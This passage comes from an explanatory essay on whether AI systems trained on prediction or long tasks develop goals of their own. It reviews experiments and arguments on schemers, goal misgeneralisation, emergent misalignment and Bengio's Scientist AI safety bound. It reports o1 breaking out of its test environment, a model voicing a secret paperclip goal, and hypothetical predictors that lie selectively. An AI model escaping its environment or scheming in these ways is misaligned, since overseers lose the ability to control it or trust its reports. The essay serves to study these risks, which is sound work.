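How a system learned doesn't settle what it has become, however. A later post on the same blog, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes this point by comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about children, and a monk may decide never to have any. The post argues that a system that learned by predicting can likewise really think. The comparison also weakens the case for a simulator without aims, because evolution selected for one thing and produced minds that want many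 others. But evolution selected animals for how they acted in the world, which a base model doesn't do during training.

Mara's goal resembles a task goal because the prompt supplies it and it disappears when the story ends. The network would have a standing goal only if it favoured some outcome across many different stories.

### One character among many

Most people use chatbots rather than base models. A base model can act as a simple chatbot if its prompt begins with examples of a helpful assistant answering questions, but developers now usually add *post-training*, which adjusts the model to give answers that score well with people or on tasks. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines one of the many characters the model learned to simulate, a character they call the Assistant. They credit earlier discussions of this idea, including janus's.

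Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model also began to express a desire to harm humans. This didn't happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each answer implies about the person giving it. Someone who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is following instructions.

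They also wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model supplied a goal that would suit an AI with a secret. Someone looking for hidden goals could easily mistake this for the model admitting to a goal it really has.

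Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything a chatbot does. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the characters, and any goals belong to them. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster that people draw wearing a friendly mask, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.

A "router" view lies in between. If a company trained a chatbot to keep people talking, the network might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

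In one test of these views, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one of two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water, which it strongly disprefers. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's.

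It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it gave the preferred task a much higher probability, while the base model usually stayed near 50%. For a fair coin, 88 to 1 is a much worse forecast than an even one, with an expected loss of about 2.25 compared with 0.69.

This suggests that post-training made Claude more than a predictor of ordinary text, but it doesn't show where the preference lies. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may show up in every character the network simulates. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. Outside conversations, the model usually behaves like a base model. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting,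 it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

### Learning from one's own bad example

The AI researchers Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez suggested distinguishing an agent from a predictor by showing a model examples in which it behaved badly and seeing what it does next. An agent that aims to behave well should do so regardless of the examples, while a predictor should treat them as evidence that it is predicting someone who behaves badly, and continue the pattern.

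Suppose a model has learned that 90% of bookkeepers are careful and get 5% of their entries wrong, while the other 10% are careless and get 60% wrong. For a bookkeeper it knows nothing about, the chance of an error is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 10.5%

After three wrong entries in a row, the bookkeeper is 99.5% likely to be careless, and the chance of another error rises to about 60%. If the model writes the next entry by sampling from this forecast, the entry will be wrong about 60% of the time, even if the model can do the sum perfectly.

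Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of competence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked the models to keep a running total as new words came in. In some runs, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Each answer was scored only on whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, so earlier errors didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy also fell when the history was error-free, so length alone causes some of the decline, but planted errors made it fall further. Larger models had the same problem, but thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not.

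Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on prediction causes the effect. This explanation fits the bookkeeper example, but every model they tested had learned by predicting text, so they had no comparison group. Bad arithmetic is also weak evidence about a system's goals.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would copy another model's departure from their assigned goal. The models managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while receiving messages that urged them to reduce emissions. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards reducing emissions. The newer models showed almost no drift when they managed the fund from the start. The researchers then gave the newer models a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more steps.

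In another experiment, each model spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then edited its original instructions to say that it should minimise emissions, and left its own earlier decisions in view. The results for several models were:

| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After a change to its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
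| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identified the assigned goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identified the assigned goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |

In both experiments, Qwen3-235B behaved as Pfau and Perez would expect a predictor to behave. But a system with a standing goal of making money would also have ignored the new instructions in the second experiment. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the model had missed the change or had deliberately kept to the old goal.

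Doing well on the test is ambiguous too. A predictor will generate a correction if it predicts that the Assistant would notice and correct its mistakes. So GPT-5.1's recovery might show only that post-training made its character stable enough to outweigh 30 steps of contrary evidence. Thinking models generally did better in both studies, perhaps because developers train them more heavily on completing tasks. Writing out their reasoning may also help them follow the instructions instead of continuing the pattern.

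### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a network differs from the characters it predicts, but they draw a more worrying conclusion. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of their online supplement, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She doesn't become drunk herself. If she did, she might confuse one drunk with another and predict them less accurately, so training for accuracy would tend to keep her sober.

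People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this works because human brains share a basic structure. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so they expect it to predict anger by some method other than becoming angry. They conclude that its human behaviour is a mask, with something unknown and not very human behind it.

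The comparison with an actress is a good argument that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one of them, but a weaker argument that the machinery has aims. An actress has aims because she was a person before she learned her parts, so the comparison assumes that the machinery has aims too, which a critic would dispute. Janus's comparison with physics assumes that it has none.

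The disagreement affects what developers should do. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data so that the Assistant has better role models. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made the assistant behave better. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be giving a performance. Both sides could expect such a model to be kind in ordinary conversation, but they would disagree about what it would do if it had aims of its own that conflicted with the character's.

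A bias that appeared across unrelated characters would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If a base model's stories about saboteurs, bakers and astronauts all turned towards the same unlikely ending, and this made its predictions less accurate, no single character's goals would explain the pattern. The coin test checks for this kind of bias, and the base model showed little sign of it. The post-trained model did show a bias, but towards tasks the Assistant prefers, which isn't evidence of alien aims.

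Researchers could also look inside the network for a representation of a goal that stays active whichever character is speaking and changes the output when altered. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models mostly reuse internal features from their base models. In one study, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, so researchers may be missing less familiar ones. Comparing the two models also wouldn't reveal an aim that the base model had already acquired while learning to predict.

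### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues worry about a different source of unwanted goals. They think a system trained to imitate human writing may also come to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Their Scientist AI design is meant to prevent this by changing how the training data present what people say, a step they call *contextualisation*.

Every record has to be either a factual observation or a *communication act*. Factual observations are direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computations. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, place and date. Most ordinary writing falls into this category.

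If Mara's diary contained the sentence "I must flood the town", a base model would learn to produce sentences like it. The Scientist AI would instead receive a record that Mara wrote those words in her diary on 3 May, and would have to explain why she wrote them. She may want to flood the town, or she may be drafting a novel. The Scientist AI represents the goal as something that may be true of Mara, and it is not trained to write as she does.

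When a source makes a claim, the design also requires the predictor to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why the source made it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim on a Flat Earth Society page that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The predictor can be certain that the claim appears on the page and still give it almost no chance of being true.

Contextualisation lets a user ask whether the dam is safe separately from what Mara would say about it. A base model asked about the dam may answer as a typical writer would have, while the Scientist AI returns a probability that the dam is safe. Contextualisation is meant to stop the predictor from adopting Mara's goals, but someone could still use the predictor to simulate her by asking for the probability of each possible next word in her diary and using the answers to write more of it.

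It also doesn't directly address the aims that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which wouldn't come from any character. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on consequence-invariant training to guard against those aims.

Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. One difficulty is that subjects such as politics and history offer few verified facts to learn from, and most of the evidence is what people said. A predictor trained on measurements and proofs has to apply the distinction between truth and assertion to these subjects too. Bengio and colleagues assume that it can, and acknowledge that experiments would have to confirm this.

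Their design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so a developer couldn't simply convert one. They do suggest retraining an existing model on contextualised data to test whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

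## What training selects for

Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI to learn only by explaining its data. Most developers also train AI systems on tasks, such as fixing software, and reinforce whatever led to success. Success at a long task depends on how a system reacts when something goes wrong. Many people who expect capable AI to have goals think this kind of training will produce those goals.

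### Why long tasks favour persistence

Suppose a water authority wants a program that can run a dam through a 90-day rainy season without help. It trains many versions in a simulator and, after each simulated season, reinforces the behavior of the successful ones.

On 5% of days, something unforeseen happens. A gate jams, or the river washes away a gauge. One version follows a fixed schedule, and the town floods the first time this happens. Another version looks for a different way to keep the town dry and finds one nine times out of ten. Their chances of success depend on how long the task lasts:

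| Length of task | Fixed schedule | Looks for another way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 days | 60% | 95% |
| 90 days | 1% | 64% |

Both versions nearly always succeed at one-day tasks, so training will do little to favour either. Over 90 days, the second version succeeds about 64 times as often, so training will strongly favour it.

The second version steers, because it keeps the town dry despite varied obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" for roughly this behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of their online supplement, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment in 2024 to fix a broken test. o1 was steering towards a task goal, since it was trying to complete the test OpenAI had set.

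Training won't necessarily produce the target the authority intended. A version that aimed to keep the high street's flood gauge at zero would do as well in the simulator as one that aimed to keep the street dry. The two would behave differently only if the gauge broke or somebody moved it.

The task in the simulator also never changes, so a version with a built-in aim of keeping the town dry does as well as one that reads its target from an instruction. If the authority varied the task, asking for a dry town one season and a full reservoir the next, a version that always put the town first would fail some seasons. Long tasks favour systems that keep a target until the task ends, but if the tasks also vary, training favours systems that drop the target afterwards.

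Training on varied tasks still wouldn't remove every standing goal. A system whose only goal was a high score would work hard at each task because that would earn one. Until it found a way to raise its score without doing the work, it would behave just like a system that followed instructions.

### From thermostats to beavers

In *The Road to Wanting*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why natural selection kept producing animals that behave as though they want things. They start with a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. It keeps a house comfortable in many kinds of weather, but it can't predict or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

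Yudkowsky and Soares next describe a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. Each time she went in, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He reported repeating this 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight inside after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows what was happening in either wasp's brain, but the second wasp behaved as though she had learned that her routine wasn't working.

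Yudkowsky and Soares, who admit they are not experts on beavers, suggest that a beaver may be able to picture how a few more twigs would stop a leak. If the first twigs are rotten and break, it might look for twigs of a different colour. If so, it has a world model, a way to evaluate outcomes and a planner, though nobody designed them.

Each step makes an animal a little better at dealing with surprises, so natural selection can favour the early steps whether or not the later ones follow. Training also works by small improvements. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who memorises turns, such as a sharp left at the petrol station, with one who learns the street map. The second driver can plan routes she has never driven.

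The usefulness of predicting outcomes is a good reason to expect training to produce world models and planners, but a weaker reason to expect it to produce goals that persist across tasks. A taxi driver with a good map can take passengers wherever they ask to go, and they would complain if she always drove to the beach. Natural selection, in contrast, always favored the beavers that left more descendants. Language models trained to follow many users' instructions are more like the taxi driver because their task changes with each request, although a model could still learn to pursue the reward it gets in training.

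The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an analogy with evolution and offering no theory that data could refute. The criticism applies to the argument about long tasks if "wanting" means only steering, because any system that finishes a difficult task would then count as wanting something. A testable version of the argument would predict that training on longer tasks makes systems pursue targets that no user has set.

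### Answering without wanting

Suppose an engineer asks a program which gate setting is most likely to keep the town dry until the end of the season, and it gives a good answer. To guard against sabotage, she then asks which setting is most likely to flood the town, and it answers just as well. A program can evidently work out how to achieve an outcome without having that outcome as a goal.

The main objection to the argument about long tasks is that language models can already suggest ways around obstacles, but the user sets their goal by typing a request. If pursuing that goal counts as wanting, the user can change what the model wants by typing something else. The danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires a goal that the user can't change so easily.

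Supporters of the argument reply that nobody can get a complete plan for a long project as a single answer. If the river gauge has ten possible readings each morning, there are 10^90 possible sequences of readings over the season. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10^80, so nobody could write down a plan with an instruction for every sequence.

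The program could instead recommend running a planner that reacts to each day's reading, and the authority would then have to make sure that this planner is safe. Or it could recommend that the engineer come back each morning for the next instruction. She would then carry out a long plan one step at a time, perhaps without understanding where it leads.

*Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that the best plan for a difficult project uses all of the owner's resources, and that the AI itself is one of the most powerful of these. A tool that only searches for the best plan may therefore recommend giving the AI a larger role.

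Long projects do seem to need something that keeps adjusting the plan toward a target as events unfold, but the target could be stored outside the network. The engineer could supply it by asking the same question every morning. If she asks how to drain the reservoir on the fortieth morning instead, a program that keeps no record of her earlier questions has no stored target that would make it resist the change.

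The program could still have a standing goal if its training gave it one, and that depends partly on what the authority rewards. Scoring the program on whether the town stayed dry all season reinforces advice that works over 90 days, including advice nobody understands. The authority could instead ask an expert to grade each day's advice by how sensible it looked. That would give the program less encouragement to pursue distant outcomes, though it might learn to please the expert. The program would also get no credit for good advice the expert failed to recognise, so it might perform worse on hard problems.

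### Why tools may lose to agents

Even if useful AI doesn't need to act on its own, people may prefer AI that does. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools, one about money and the other about intelligence.

The economic reason is that a human who has to approve every action slows the system down. If a trader takes half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. People may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes chess contests in which humans played with computer assistance. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the humans contributed less, and by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

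Customers also usually want a result rather than advice. A person who asks for directions wants to reach her destination, and a self-driving car would take her there. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them.

This pressure comes from what people choose to build, so it could make agents common even if prediction never produced a goal by itself. But customers pay for agents that pursue the customers' goals. They would pay less for a travel agent that booked the flights it preferred, if they noticed. Competition therefore favors agents with task goals, though standing goals could spread along with them if they were hard to detect or made an agent more effective.

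Gwern's other reason is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data and decide how to use its computing time. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can imitate a tool by only communicating, and it can also act when acting would help.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. But developers have to find that agent, and Gwern notes that it needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. An agent that sometimes opens a gate when it should only print a forecast may do worse than a program that can't open gates.

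Many of the choices Gwern describes, such as which part of a picture a network should examine closely, happen inside the computation. They don't require a goal about the wider world, and neither does the flood program's choice of which simulation to run. Bengio and colleagues would leave other choices, such as which experiment to run, to code outside the predictor.

### A planner that nobody wrote

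The puzzle game Sokoban provides some of the clearest evidence that training on success can produce planning. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one rests on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained to solve puzzles planned ahead or had only learned a large collection of good habits. The network learned through 250 million steps of trial and error. Each puzzle had four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure, although its design let it perform three rounds of computation before each move.

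The researchers first checked whether the network's internal activity contained information about its future moves. They trained simple formulas, known as linear probes, to predict from this activity whether the network would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The network had apparently worked out something about its future moves that a simple formula couldn't get from the board.

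The researchers then used the probes to watch plans form. In one puzzle, the network first planned an obvious route for a box. That route turned out to be blocked, and the network replaced it with a longer one. It built some routes forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets, and worked on several at once.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans inside the network, and its behaviour changed to follow them. The researchers also found that the plans appeared in training around when the network began to benefit from extra computation.

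The network learned to predict the effects of its moves and to act on those predictions, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that rewarding success can produce planning that nobody programmed. But the evidence comes from a single network in one small game, and the network's layout matched the puzzle's grid, which probably made planning easier to learn.

The experiment doesn't show that the Sokoban network had a standing goal. The network pushed boxes onto targets in every puzzle, but it was never trained on any other task. To test for a standing goal, researchers would have to instruct it to do something else, such as leave one target empty, and see whether it filled the target anyway. This network had no way to receive such an instruction.

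### The wrong goal

A 2022 experiment shows that a network can learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

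"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. The records of the second dam likewise fitted two explanations of the floods equally well. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, but that remedy works only if somebody has thought of the difference between the two goals in advance.

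CoinRun comes closer to showing a standing goal than Sokoban does, because the network kept going to the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else. But nobody instructed the network to get the coin, and it might not have been aiming for the end either, since a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would have produced much the same behaviour. A level in which the character had to go left for a long time to reach the end would help tell a goal from a habit.

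In both games, the trainers rewarded the network for the outcomes of its actions. The results therefore provide little evidence about a system that learned only to predict, because its training included no such reward.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues base their case for a safe predictor on consequence-invariant training. Under this method, developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, once people use them. This rule applies to how developers score the predictor, update the network and choose which saved version to keep.

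Choosing between trained forecasters can select for their effects on the world, even if no individual training run does. For example, a water authority could train five forecasters entirely on old records, try each in a different town for a year and keep the one whose town had the fewest floods.

The predictor can still learn about consequences. It can predict that an evacuation order will save lives, and training can correct it if that forecast conflicts with its training data. But training can't favour the predictor for causing an evacuation through its forecast.

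Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider changes that rearrange the possible futures without altering the past or how likely the futures were before the predictor saw any data. For example, a change could swap heads and tails in future tosses of a fair coin. The training process must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way. It would break this rule if it favoured one predictor because of the future that predictor led to.

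They illustrate this with a point that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is accurate once published. A predictor could bring the point to +10, while keeping every forecast accurate, by forecasting a 75% chance of moving right whenever the point was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above.

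Swapping left and right turns −5 into +5. A symmetric predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of moving right at +5 must therefore forecast a 75% chance of moving left at −5. The predictor that steers towards +10 forecasts moving right at both positions, so it isn't symmetric.

The protection has gaps. A predictor could steer towards zero without breaking the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image. Real outcomes also rarely come in mirror-image pairs. A flooded town differs from a dry one in many ways, and no simple way of swapping one for the other would leave the rest of the world unchanged. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they leave as an open question.

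Only the training process has to have this symmetry. An untrained network gives arbitrary answers, which will almost certainly favour some outcomes over others by accident, and a partly trained network may still do so. Removing the reward for steering therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor will never steer.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues try to limit how often such accidents would be dangerous. The designers name a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human control. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it with the outside code that blocks risky answers raises the odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never publishing any answer.

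Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Newly initialised (untrained) predictors are sorted into narrow bands by loss, and R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. A predictor's loss measures how far its answers are from the honest ones, which are the probabilities that the data and the initial assumptions justify.

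C_bad limits how much training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If one in a million untrained predictors in a band is dangerous and C_bad is 10, then at most ten in a million of the predictors that training brings to that band are dangerous.

Almost every untrained network forecasts badly, and training produces networks that forecast well. The comparison therefore has to be between networks in the same loss band, to separate this improvement from any tendency of training to favour dangerous networks.

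The proof is short. Training leaves the predictor in one band or another, and in each band the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than this either. The bound is useful only if the product is small:

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 | One in a billion |
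| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 1, which rules nothing out |

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many mistakes that fit together. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, for a total of 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

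The calculation depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that 1% of predictors had a single false belief about how vulnerable people react to flattery, and that this belief caused all 10,000 mistakes. Then 1% of predictors would be dangerous, and a C_bad of 100 would be enough to make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues say that their calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the calculation makes dangerous predictors look much rarer than they would be if one error could cause many others.

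The value of C_bad is harder to argue about. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, but its proof doesn't show that C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because consequence-invariant training gives the network no information about which predictors would cause harm. Training could increase the share of dangerous predictors only if something it rewards happened to correlate with danger.

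Yudkowsky and Soares think that a network trained purely to predict would eventually learn to steer. If they are right, the most accurate networks might be disproportionately likely to have aims of their own. Such a network could answer nearly every question honestly and lie only when a lie served its aims, so its loss would barely change. The theorem's R_shell or C_bad would then be large for accurate predictors, even without any reward for causing harm.

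Bengio and colleagues consider a hidden planner like this and reply that it would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which they expect to be rare at any level of loss. So the two sides disagree about how often training for accuracy also produces that pattern. Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

Another, simpler result requires no assumption about how small C_bad is. With unlimited computing power, the predictor's answers would approach the honest ones, and a system that used honest answers would be safe if the outside code limited the total risk well enough. But this result applies only in the limit, and a real predictor might be dangerous before it got there.

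Both results depend on the outside code working over a long period. The code checks one answer at a time, and small risks can compound across answers. If each of 10,000 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.001, together they would multiply those odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues treat the honest predictor's safety over its whole period of use as an additional assumption that designers would have to check.

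Even a very small bound wouldn't show that a predictor has no goals, because the theorem concerns the harm a predictor would cause, not its goals. A predictor with a standing goal might not count as dangerous, either because the goal was harmless or because the outside code blocked the answers that served it, and a predictor with no goals could count as dangerous if its errors happened to combine in a harmful way. The people using a predictor may still care more about the harm it would cause than about whether it has goals.

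### Counting possible AIs

R_shell is small if dangerous predictors are a tiny share of the possibilities. People who expect AI to be dangerous often use the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, the result will probably be an X. One such argument is that only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI will probably have a goal that isn't.

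The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined a counting argument about *schemers*, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. An AI that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims can have only a narrow range of goals. If goals were picked at random from all those that lead to good behaviour in training, the result would nearly always be a schemer. Carlsmith relies mainly on a looser version of the argument, which gives schemers a substantial probability because there are many ways to produce one.

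In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning because a similar argument would imply that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of night on the river, and the flood program has records of 900. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the other 100 kinds as "flood" or "dry", and all of them fit the records. Only one is completely correct, and nearly all are about as accurate on those 100 kinds as tossing a coin. Going by the count alone, we would expect the program to do no better than chance on new kinds of night. But trained networks often do much better, because training strongly favours some patterns over others.

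A defender of Carlsmith's argument can reply that this success took years of work. Early researchers had good reason to worry that their networks would memorise the records and fail on new cases, and they had to find methods to prevent it. Nobody has equally reliable methods for choosing an AI's goals. Researchers could also check forecasts on new cases and try again when they were wrong, whereas a successful schemer would hide that training had failed to give it the intended goals.

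This reply gives a reason to worry about schemers, but the reason rests mostly on what developers don't know about training, not on the number of possible goals. Carlsmith's argument also counts the different goals an AI might have, so it assumes that the AI has a goal. It can't show that a system trained only to predict would have one.

The same criticism applies to R_shell. Dangerous predictors may be extremely rare among untrained networks, but so are good forecasters, and training finds those easily. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by comparing predictors with equal loss and by including C_bad to measure what training favours. Their argument is therefore more careful than one that only counts predictors, but its conclusion depends on a number they can't calculate.

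They do suggest a way to test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers could train many predictors independently, group those with similar losses and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, since a search of 1,000 predictors would probably miss a danger present in one out of every 10,000.

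## When behaviour shows that a system has a goal

The CoinRun network may have been aiming for the end of the level, or it may only have had a habit of running right. Watching it play the training levels couldn't show which. According to one long-running argument, an observer often needs much less evidence than this case suggests to conclude that a system has goals. On this view, a system capable enough to avoid wasting resources must make consistent choices, and a system that makes consistent choices has goals.

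### From avoiding losses to having goals

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so opening the gate at the first dam is a lottery with a 2% chance of a flood. The theorem places four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

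- **Completeness:** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that both gambles otherwise lead to Z.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

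The continuity axiom rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. An agent that prefers a full reservoir to a half-full one, and a half-full one to a flood, must accept some tiny risk of a flood to get a full reservoir instead of a half-full one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can describe it as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

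A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. The flood program with cost rules from three departments is vulnerable to one because its preferences violate transitivity. It prefers half-open gates to closed ones, closed to fully open, and fully open to half-open. Suppose it will pay up to $100 to switch to a setting it prefers, and a contractor charges $50 to move the gates. Starting from half-open, the program pays $50 for fully open gates, $50 more for closed ones and another $50 for half-open ones. Each round returns the gates to where they started and loses the program $150, so after 20 rounds it has lost $3,000.

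A program with any consistent ranking would stop paying to change settings once it reached its favourite, as Yudkowsky points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Someone can rank three pizza toppings in six consistent ways, and none is more logical than the others.

People have built an argument about advanced AI on these results:

1. Unless one can describe a system as maximising expected utility, it will accept a sure loss in some situation.
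2. A sufficiently capable system won't accept sure losses.
3. One can therefore describe such a system as maximising expected utility.
4. A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals, and will probably seek resources and resist being switched off.

If competence were enough to show that a system had goals, people could conclude that it had them without knowing how engineers built or trained it.

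### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals in any worrying sense. Imagine a robot whose motors take orders from a random number generator. Every second it twitches left or right, and it does nothing else. One can still write down a utility function that it maximises:

U(history) = 1 if the robot makes exactly the twitches that it in fact makes, and 0 otherwise

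A robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score under a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, and no other behaviour scores as well. A utility function can be built the same way for a stone, a bottle cap or a chess champion, by defining success as whatever the thing does. So the fact that some utility function fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system has goals. It doesn't suggest that the system is dangerous either, because the twitching robot has no use for money or power.

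A machine with the goal of twitching as much as possible might stockpile spare parts and guard its power supply. The twitching robot does neither, and if it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

The trick depends on assigning utility to whole histories. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains how this also undermines the money pump argument. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted a holiday. The flood program might likewise have paid $150 because it preferred histories in which the gates move through all their settings, perhaps to stop them from rusting.

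People have many reasonable preferences about histories, and we would exclude these if we let utility depend only on how things stand at a single moment. A pianist wants to play a whole piece, and hearing the last note with a false memory of the rest wouldn't satisfy her. The restriction also doesn't quite work, because the world never returns to exactly the same state. When the gates are half-open again, it is an hour later and the contractor is richer, so somebody has to decide which differences matter before calling the two states the same.

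A defender of the original argument can reply that nobody expects a real AI to have the goal of going in circles. Developers train systems on results, so a program that spent $3,000 moving gates to no purpose would score badly and training would change it. This expectation is reasonable, but it comes from facts about training, not from the theorem. It assumes that developers reward outcomes, which they do when they train a system on long tasks but not when they train one to forecast old records.

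### What the theorems leave out

Shah accepted for the sake of argument that a capable system would look as if it maximised expected utility, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Researchers often cite "coherence theorems" to support the claim that any system which doesn't maximise expected utility can be led into a sure loss. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none establishes this claim.

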